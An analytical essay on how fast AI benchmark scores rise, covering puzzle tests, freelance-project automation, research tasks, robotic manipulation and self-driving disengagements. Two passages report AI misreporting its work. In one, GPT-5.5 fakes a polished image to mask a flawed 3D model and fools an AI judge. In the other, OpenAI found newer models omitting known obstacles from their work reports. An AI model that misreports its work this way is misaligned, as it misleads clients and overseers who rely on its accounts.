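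Scores on the standard harness have since become harder to track. *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November but doesn't name the harness. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result. Readers who treat these scores and the 7.8% from July as one trend would repeat the mistake that TNW corrected.

### What a low score predicted

Scores also rose quickly on a third test, FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI built from 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection, so faulty problems may have held down some of the early scores.

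The table converts the three rises into log-odds. For comparison, if the length of METR software tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, and each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, then the log-odds of success on a given task rise by 0.15 a month.

| Test | Score at launch | Later score | Gain in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 4%, March 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 0.3 |
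| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 0.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.4%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 1.2 |

Anyone who took the launch scores as a sign of slow progress was badly wrong. All three tests moved at least twice as fast as METR's software tasks. That doesn't mean that the underlying abilities grew more than twice as fast, because a set of similar puzzles tends to fall all at once. A model that learns to keep track of the rules in one game can probably do so in the others, whereas fixing a bug and training a neural network have less in common. (ARC-AGI-3 scores also measure efficiency rather than a chance of success, so log-odds serve there only to stretch the ends of the scale.)

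Low scores are uninformative because nobody can tell whether a model at 0.4% has just improved from 0.05%, although that would be a gain of about 2 in log-odds. On the official harness, OpenAI's successive models GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. In percentage points, the second gain was more than seven times the first, and ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". In log-odds, both gains were about 3.0. The models may have been improving just as fast while their scores were still very low.

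A low score doesn't guarantee fast progress either. Models took about five years to come close to solving the original ARC test, which dates from 2019. The designers chose all of these puzzles because models failed them, and the three in the table are well known partly because scores on them rose so fast. These three cases refute the rule that a near-zero score means a long wait, but they don't establish that it means fast progress.

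The scores don't directly measure how well a model does real work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier review of failed games, describes novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as the demands the games share with real-world tasks. After Astra's success, the foundation stressed the differences: the games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. It had said from the start that saturating the test wouldn't prove that general intelligence had arrived. Both descriptions are accurate. The games test whether a model can manage without instructions, but by design they leave out everyday knowledge, and a program checks every result. Complete projects require that knowledge and have no program to check every result.

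### Freelance jobs

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work that people have already been paid to do. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the job platform Upwork supplied 550 projects, of which 240 passed checks for completeness and quality. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean time was almost 29 hours. The index leaves out physical work and any job that needs direct contact with the client, so an agent can't ask what an unclear brief means.

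The agent gets the brief and the client's files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent achieved 2.5%, or about six projects. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In the results published by July 2026, GPT-5.5 had 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 had 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 had 16.1%. The evaluators could score only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model, but even if it had failed all the others, its rate would be 14.6%.

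An increase from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months is a doubling every three months. That figure is uncertain because the starting point depends on six projects. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the doubling time could be anywhere from about two to five and a half months due to chance alone.

The test conditions also changed. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the newer set-up. A second agent acted as a demanding client, which opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project because its tokens cost more, while the other models could spend $50. Some of the gain therefore came from the checking and the budget. Among models with the $50 limit, the best score rose from 2.5% to 8.3%, or 0.16 log-odds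 a month. That is almost exactly the pace on METR's software tasks, though the added checking contributed to this gain too.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with AI judges. A judge calibrated on older models ranked the new ones correctly but badly overrated them, giving GPT-5.5 nearly three times its real score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model itself was flawed. The judge would have had to open the file in the right software and inspect the geometry to notice the flaws.

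This error would have distorted the trend as well as the level, because the automated judge scored old models roughly correctly but new ones too high. An automated version of the index would have shown Opus 4.8 at about 21%, an eightfold rise since launch instead of the actual threefold one. Whole-project tests have so few data points because human evaluation is slow and expensive, but cheaper automated evaluation can exaggerate growth.

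### Research and office work

Research is harder to judge than a floor plan, since even experts may disagree about whether a result is convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original papers assessed the results and rejected both. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

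The trial's two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, so it is more useful for showing where the agents failed. They finished the research without getting stuck on the programming that software benchmarks measure, but people who knew the subject wouldn't accept the work.

OpenAI has far more data from its own staff's work, which Naam cites against the benchmarks. He is right that the agents' performance was still low, since in October 2026 they failed at most tasks that take a person four to eight hours. But between March and October their success rates on tasks of two to eight hours rose by 0.15 to 0.18 log-odds a month, again about the same pace as on METR's suite. Only the figures for 80% success support his view that progress is slow.

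The average also depends on the mix of tasks. The agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users, and that gap equals 13 to 16 months of progress at the rates above. A small change in the mix could therefore easily make average progress look faster or slower than it is.

OpenAI is also rating its own models. In its November assessment, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It also found that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Such an omission doesn't change the score on a benchmark with hidden tests, but it can make the result of a research project misleading, because the person in charge may rely on the report.

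AI appears to do better on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a trial on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each earning an average of 65% of the points by the standards the staff apply to one another. In February, Ho had tried something similar with his own job. AI failed every task, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

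The October result can't show whether his forecast came true early, because the 65% is a partial-credit score. On OSWorld 2.0, partial credit was much higher than the share of tasks finished. The RLI's 16.1% counts only completed work.

### A missing ability or many ordinary steps

Models may score low on complete projects because they lack some ability that most projects need, such as judging by eye whether a design looks right. Or they may be able to do every part of the work, but a project has so many parts that something usually goes wrong.

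The second explanation makes a surprisingly definite prediction. Suppose a project has $n$ steps, each with a small chance $f$ of failing, and every step must succeed. The chance of finishing is

$$S=(1-f)^n\approx e^{-nf}$$

Halving $f$ halves the exponent, so $S$ becomes its square root, however many steps there are. The square root of 2.5% is 15.8%. Halving the chance that agents fail at each step would therefore be enough to produce the whole rise on the RLI from October 2025 to July 2026, which was more than sixfold. Another halving would bring the score to 40%, and one more to 63%.

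A missing ability can produce the same two scores. If four fifths of the projects need something the models can't do at all, and success on the remaining fifth rises from 12.5% to 80%, the overall score rises from 2.5% to 16%. It can't go above 20% unless the models gain the missing ability.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 | Eight months later | Sixteen months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per step keep halving | 2.5% | 16% | 40% | 63% |
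| Four fifths of projects need a missing ability | 2.5% | 16% | below 20% | below 20%, or a sudden jump |

Both rows are greatly simplified, since real projects differ in difficulty and an ability is rarely completely absent. But they show why the two published scores aren't enough to determine whether performance on the RLI is about to rise or stall.

新智元 reports that on the RLI, unlike in programming, projects that took people longer weren't reliably harder for AI. This counts against the simplest version of the many-steps explanation, in which every hour of work carries the same risk of failure. Under that version, agents that complete 16% of 11.5-hour projects would complete 62% of three-hour projects and only 1% of 29-hour ones. The finding doesn't refute the explanation altogether, because an hour of animation and an hour of data analysis may involve very different numbers of steps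 for a machine. Human hours could be a poor measure of steps here, just as the length of a video was a poor measure of how hard it is to answer questions about it.

The trouble with AI judges looks more like a missing or very weak ability. The Center for AI Safety thinks the judges fail because they can't operate professional software and look at the result as a client would. It thinks this is also the agents' greatest weakness. Fable 5's attempt at designing a ring was clearly better than those of earlier models but still looked unprofessional on close inspection. If an agent can't see what is wrong with the ring, more attempts won't help.

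On the other hand, the Center for AI Safety credits the checking agent with turning extra money into better work. If the models had lacked what the projects required, a second copy of the same kind of model would have added little, but it evidently could find some mistakes that the first could then correct. Kirgis and colleagues' trial fits neither explanation neatly, since the agents completed a long series of engineering steps but fell short in judging what would count as a good answer.

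On ARC-AGI-3 in July, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared unable to learn from experience in an unfamiliar game, in large part because the harness kept deleting what the model had worked out. Before concluding that a model can't do something, evaluators should therefore change the memory, tools and budget and see whether the failure goes away. If it does, better software may raise scores within weeks, without a new model.

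If it doesn't, the pattern of failures becomes more informative than the total. If the many-steps explanation is right, partial scores should rise first, extra checking should keep helping, and new successes should appear in most of the RLI's 23 fields, starting with the projects that have the fewest parts. If an ability is missing, successes should be concentrated in the fields that don't need it, while projects in the other fields keep failing for the same reason. A breakthrough would then raise scores across those other fields together, and the total could jump after months of little apparent change.

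## Robotic manipulation and driving

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, and every other test discussed so far also takes place on a computer. Many people expect AI to lag in robotics. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning only briefly.

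Moravec observed that robots lag behind AI that works on a computer, and the evidence for this is strong. It is much harder to establish whether robots are also improving more slowly, because few tests of robots have used the same tasks for more than a year.

### What handling objects demands

Manipulation is a robot's handling of physical objects, such as grasping, folding or inserting them. To make microwave popcorn, a robot has to find the bag in its camera images, judge how far away it is, and move its gripper there without knocking anything over. If it is off by a few centimetres, it misses the grasp. The robot then has to grip the bag firmly enough to lift it, open a hinged door and press one small button. If the bag slips, the robot has to detect this and try another way.

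Long tasks add further difficulties. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes several that its authors faced while winning the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework. Small errors add up over thousands of time steps. The same view can also call for different actions. For example, a robot holding a radio sees nearly the same thing whether it has just picked the radio up or is about to put it back. The training examples show only successes, so a robot that drops something is in a situation that was not in its training examples.

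Most current robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate people operating a robot by remote control. The model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and usually an instruction, and predicts the next short stretch of movement. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes a model that predicts 30 commands at a time, about a second's worth. The robot carries out some of them, then the model predicts again from new images. A newer type, the world action model, also predicts the next camera images.

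To score a model, developers run each task many times from slightly different starting arrangements and count the successes. The score depends heavily on how much the arrangements differ.

### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

The most widely used test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. By 2025 many models scored above 95%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions are shifted by amounts too small to see. A model can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

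The researchers checked this by changing the scenes. When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. It also made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. Several models that scored above 90% on the standard test fell to zero when the researchers moved objects. The best of the three they tested, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, still scored 38% on one group of tasks.

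*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for three models that scored almost the same on the original test.

| | Original | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
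| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% |

Part of the difference comes from hardware. OpenVLA-OFT has a camera on the robot's wrist, which keeps its close-up view when the main camera moves. A version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the version with it.

The good results for reworded instructions are misleading, because a model that ignores its instructions will look robust to changes in their wording. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the robot usually went for the soup.

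Newer models score higher on the altered tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.0% on the 10,030 altered versions in LIBERO-Plus, without extra training for them. In the 2025 study, the best model averaged about 73% across the seven kinds of change. Scores therefore did not improve on the original test that year, but rose by roughly 0.4 log-odds on the altered one. That is less than a quarter of the pace on METR's software tasks, though the comparison probably understates progress because the 2026 model was not selected as the best of its year. Moving the camera or the robot remains the hardest change. A model described in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scores 98% under altered lighting, but 70% when the camera is moved and 66% when the robot is moved.

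Altered tests also have selection problems. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the designers of LIBERO-Plus ran four leading models on every task and sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of the models succeeded. The hardest level therefore contains tasks that all four failed, and scores on it will rebound partly by luck, as they would on any test built from models' failures.

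Benchmark designers also choose how large a change to test. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each change at three strengths. Success for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 falls from 63% to 46% to 29% as the camera moves further, and from 60% to 17% as the robot's reading of its own hand position gets noisier, but it rises from 72% to 82% when irrelevant objects are added. A headline could report any of these figures as the model's robustness.

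### Household tasks, a year apart

BEHAVIOR is much harder than LIBERO. A simulated two-armed robot on wheels must do whole household jobs, such as boxing up books or cooking bacon, which take a person operating the robot about six minutes on average. It must move between rooms and handle several objects in a workable order. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 tasks and supplied 200 human demonstrations of each.

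The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, which gives partial credit for each goal condition the robot meets. It also lists the share of attempts that complete the whole task. *Openpi Comet* (2025), the report on that year's runner-up, says that the system completes 22 of the 50 tasks, or 44%. That figure matches neither of the system's leaderboard scores, which show that it completed 11.4% of its attempts. Both figures can be right if the 22 tasks include every task the system completed at least once. Partial credit can inflate results just as much. In the household planning test in *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the best models met 59% of the goals but finished only 16% of the tasks.

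He, Ye and colleagues, who came second in the 2026 contest, report the results for both years in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), along with their own system's results on the 50 tasks that the two contests share. The time limits below are multiples of the average human time.

| | Tasks | Time limit | Q-score | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, private test | 50 | 2× | 0.260 | 12.4% |
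| 2026 winner, private test | 100 | 1.5× | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2025 winner, public test | the shared 50 | 2× | 0.261 | 11.2% |
| 2026 runner-up, public test | the shared 50 | 1.5× | 0.588 | 38.1% |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison, because He and colleagues' system did better on the 50 new tasks than on the old ones. Its score of 38.1% is 1.6 log-odds above the 2025 winner's 11.2%. Entries for the two contests closed 11 months apart, so the rate of improvement was 0.14 log-odds a month. The rate on METR's software tasks, with a four-month doubling time, is 0.15.

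With METR's usual length slope of 0.6, and every task treated as if it took the average 6.6 minutes, the same figures give a rough time horizon that rose from about 36 seconds to just under 4 minutes, doubling about every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, nearly 200 times as long. On these numbers, robots are far behind software models, as Moravec's observation suggests, but they are not improving more slowly.

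The estimate of the level is generous to the robots. The human times come from people steering a robot by remote control, which is slower than using their own hands. The robots had also seen 200 demonstrations of every task, whereas METR's software suite doesn't give models 200 worked examples of each problem. Larchenko and colleagues noted in 2025 that the contest requires very little generalisation, and they replaced the written instructions with a code number for each task.

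The rate is less certain because it rests on only two contests and, as with computer use, on an assumed length slope. It also depends on which team one follows. Larchenko and colleagues entered both years with successive versions of one model, and their Q-score on the shared tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, or 0.5 log-odds. The system from He and colleagues scored 1.4 log-odds above the same starting point. A team called The North Star went from completing 7.6% of tasks in 2025 to first place with 48.2%. The frontier moved quickly because new methods and better-equipped teams arrived, which may not continue for another year.

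Much of the gain is also specific to the contest. The general model from He and colleagues, trained on all 100 tasks, completed 21.3% of attempts. Adding modules for groups of similar tasks raised this to 26.9%. Adding modules for single skills and choosing the best settings for each task raised it to 40.9%. The full system scored 41.2% on the private test, so the gain was real. But settings chosen for each of the 100 tasks would help little with a household task outside that set.

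He and colleagues also calculated their success rate with hindsight. It is 55.2% if they keep the best configuration for each task, and 79.5% if they keep the best result ever recorded for each starting arrangement. They label both figures as cherry-picked, which other reports might not do. Self-reported scores need care even without cherry-picking. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from AutoLab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, reports 45.4% on the public test for its A²-MEAS system. The contest entry of that name completed 32.0% on the private test, though the public figure may come from a later version.

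### Better plans, the same hands

Larchenko and colleagues compared the causes of their robots' failures in the two years. On ten tasks, the success rate rose from 20% to 36%. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13 to about 7, and the robot fell over less often. But failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking up and putting down, went from about 30 to 32. This looks like an example of Moravec's observation, with planning improving and handling staying the same. But they suggest that dexterity failures could stay level even if the robot handles objects better, because fewer attempts now end early and more of them reach the difficult grasps.

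Their robot still depended heavily on what the demonstrations had shown. Its Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to zero between the two years. In seven of the ten test runs in 2026, the tray of bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, 41 centimetres below its position in all 199 training demonstrations. (The other three runs failed as well, so the shelf isn't the whole explanation.)

The team also had GPT-6 Astra, the general model that did so well on ARC-AGI-3, control the robot. Astra practised each task in the simulator, wrote notes for itself, and then controlled the robot by writing short programs. On 14 tasks it had a mean Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's own robot model. The gap is larger than it would be on average tasks, because the team chose tasks that its robot model did badly and, in most cases, had already seen Astra do better. *Scaling Online Exploration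 for Robot Agents* (2026) similarly tests its program-writing agents on six tasks that earlier entrants had struggled with, and they average 46.5%.

In a broader trial reported by He and colleagues, a system built on Astra by SenseNova and others completed 37 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. The result is still impressive because Astra isn't a specialised robot model, and only a few specialised systems did better.

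Larchenko and colleagues' Astra runs were slow and expensive, taking about 17 times as long as the simulated events and costing tens of dollars each. The simulation pauses while Astra computes, whereas a real pan left on the heat would burn. The simulator also supplies almost perfect distance measurements. Even with these advantages, Astra had trouble with pouring and with placing objects precisely.

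Success rates can be much higher in easier contests. In November 2026, *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reported a winning success rate of 99.3% in the RoboEval Challenge, on 1,000 unpublished starting arrangements per task. At the same conference, the BEHAVIOR entry from Larchenko's team came ninth, completing 27.3% of its attempts by the team's own count. Someone could therefore cite the same researcher's results from the same month to argue either that AI has solved manipulation or that it has barely begun.

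### Real robots and a cup of coffee

Simulators leave out much of what makes contact difficult, so tests on real robots matter more for forecasts, but these tests are smaller. AutoLab and Anyverse Dynamics tested their model on 12 tabletop tasks, including storage, food preparation and tool use, with 20 trials of each. It succeeded in 57.9% of trials, compared with 26.7% for π0.5. The developers ran these trials themselves, and 20 trials per task is so few that even a robot that succeeded in all of them could have a true success rate as low as 86% (at 95% confidence).

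Two independent projects compare models on real robots. RoboChallenge runs developers' models on a shared set of tasks called Table30. RoboArena has evaluators at many sites judge which of two models did better without knowing which is which. Blinding the evaluators guards against bias, and using many sites guards against tuning for one laboratory's setup. But these preferences only rank models against one another, and the ranking would stay the same if every model improved equally. Measuring the rate of progress therefore requires success rates on fixed tasks.

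No series of manipulation results is yet long and uniform enough to estimate a growth rate. LIBERO is saturated, and its altered versions date from late 2025. BEHAVIOR has two rounds with different tasks and time limits. METR's comparison of domains included one manipulation benchmark, RLBench, with 18 simulated tasks, but the written findings give no doubling time for RLBench.

The figure that people are most likely to see therefore comes from METR's January note, in which Thomas Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. He gives it in one line, as an example of how much horizons differ between domains, and METR describes no trials, robot or calculation behind it. In METR's study of code review, the same model's horizon was about 50 minutes as measured by automatic tests, 25 times as long. That gap is plausible, but the coffee figure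 works better as an illustration than as a measurement, and a single number can't show a rate of progress.

The choice of robot and training would change it greatly. AutoLab and Anyverse Dynamics had a robot make pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. The robot often failed at two steps involving the paper filter. Trying again after a failure worked 14 times out of 100 at one step and 8 times out of 100 at the other. With an added module that takes account of what the robot has just done, retries worked 94 and 82 times out of 100. The 2025 BEHAVIOR winners lacked training data for this kind of recovery. These rates cover only retries at those two steps, so they don't give a success rate for the whole cup.

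### Miles between interventions

Driving has a longer record than manipulation and the slowest trend in METR's comparison of domains. METR's July 2025 estimate for Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, is about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months.

METR used a different method for driving than it did elsewhere. Tesla's system needs a driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary, and each takeover is called a disengagement. METR took the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects reports from Tesla owners through surveys and two tracking apps. It weighted city and highway miles equally and converted distance into time at 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway. It then treated an hour without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task.

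With a constant failure rate, as in Ord's model, and an average time of $k$ between disengagements, the 50% horizon is

$$t_{50}=k\ln 2\approx 0.69\,k$$

Suppose a car averages 100 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on the highway. That is 2.5 hours of driving, so the horizon is about 1 hour 44 minutes. To reach 10,000 miles, the distance has to double 6.6 times, which would take 11 years at Tesla's rate and a little over two years at a four-month doubling time.

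Driving more on highways can raise the average distance between disengagements without any change to the software. A system that needs help every 20 miles in the city and every 200 miles on the highway will record a disengagement every 36 miles if it drives half its miles on each, but every 71 miles if it drives four fifths of them on highways. METR's equal weighting removes this problem, but it doesn't account for the difference between quiet suburbs and busy city centres.

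Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. METR warns that people may use it only in conditions they know it can handle, which would make the estimated horizon too long. This could make the trend look either faster or slower than it is. If owners come to trust newer versions on harder roads, the recorded distance will grow more slowly than the software improves. Some drivers also take over out of caution or impatience, so a disengagement doesn't always mean the system made an error that would have caused a crash.

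METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. The Tesla trend therefore doesn't follow the frontier of self-driving. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR couldn't interpret the claim and says the company doesn't publish the necessary data. The measure is even harder to apply to driverless cars, because they have no driver to take over. A fair comparison would have to use crashes or calls for remote help per mile, on similar roads. METR's estimate also covers only Tesla's software up to July 2025, and a sceptic who cites it as the pace of self-driving in general is choosing a slow series.

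Measured by failure rate, Tesla's software was improving faster than the models in Mertens and colleagues' survey of office tasks. On short trips, the chance of a disengagement halves each time the distance between disengagements doubles, so Tesla's failure rate was halving every 20 months. The failure rate in the survey halved only every two to three years, although the time horizon doubled every 2.7 months.

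### Data, trials and the cost of failure

The most common explanation for slow progress in robotics is a shortage of data. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but hardly anyone records the forces and joint angles of everyday work. BEHAVIOR's 1,950 hours of demonstrations, about a year of full-time work, count as a large collection. Recordings of recovery from mistakes are even rarer. Larchenko and colleagues wrote scripts to generate some of these recordings, and success at turning on a radio rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. With human corrections, the Q-score on another task rose from 0.267 to 0.367, though the difference could be due to chance. Using either method for 100 tasks would have taken too long.

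Practice takes longer for a robot than for a software agent. A thousand attempts at BEHAVIOR's tasks would take a real robot about 100 hours at human speed, and someone would have to reset the kitchen after each one. In simulation, Larchenko and colleagues ran that many in 20 hours on eight machines for about $300. Hardware also limits what a robot can learn from an attempt. Astra's tools didn't report contact or force, so it had to infer from images and finger positions whether it was holding something.

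Robot developers who expect faster progress reply that their models improve predictably with data, as language models did. The usual form of this claim is a power law, in which the failure rate $f$ depends on the amount of data $N$:

$$f(N)=f_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $f_0$ is the failure rate with the starting amount of data $N_0$, and $\beta$ measures how strongly more data reduces failures. If the amount of data doubles every $T$ months, failures halve every $T/\beta$ months. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as much data. If data doubles every six months, that takes 20 months, which coincidentally matches Tesla's rate. Improvement can therefore be predictable but slow. To argue that progress will be fast, developers need a large $\beta$ or very fast data collection, as well as a smooth curve.

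The BEHAVIOR results support the developers in one respect. Completion rates on the shared tasks more than tripled although each task still had the same 200 demonstrations, so a shortage of examples can't have been the only thing limiting robots in 2025. Larchenko and colleagues had concluded that their first model was undertrained, and in 2026 they trained its successor for much longer. The successor also tried to recover from mistakes more often, despite having no recovery examples, which they attribute to training on more varied tasks. But they changed the model, the training and the range of tasks together. They say they can't attribute the gain to longer training alone, and such results can't establish a power law.

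Developers can also use data from elsewhere. He and colleagues built on Cosmos 3, a model that had already learned to generate video and actions, and Astra used abilities it had learned mostly from other kinds of work. If this continues to work, some of the pace of progress in general models could carry over to robots, at least in deciding what to do next. In the trials of Astra, knowledge from other work has so far helped least with precise handling.

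Driving doesn't fit the data-shortage explanation well. Tesla can collect far more recordings from its customers' cars than any maker of household robots has, yet its trend was the slowest in METR's comparison. The consequences of failure may explain more. A coding agent that fails half the time is useful if someone can run the tests, but a car that needs rescuing on half its trips still needs a driver. To be 95% confident that a car averages at least 10,000 miles between serious errors, a developer needs about 30,000 miles without one, and has to repeat the test after each major change to the software.
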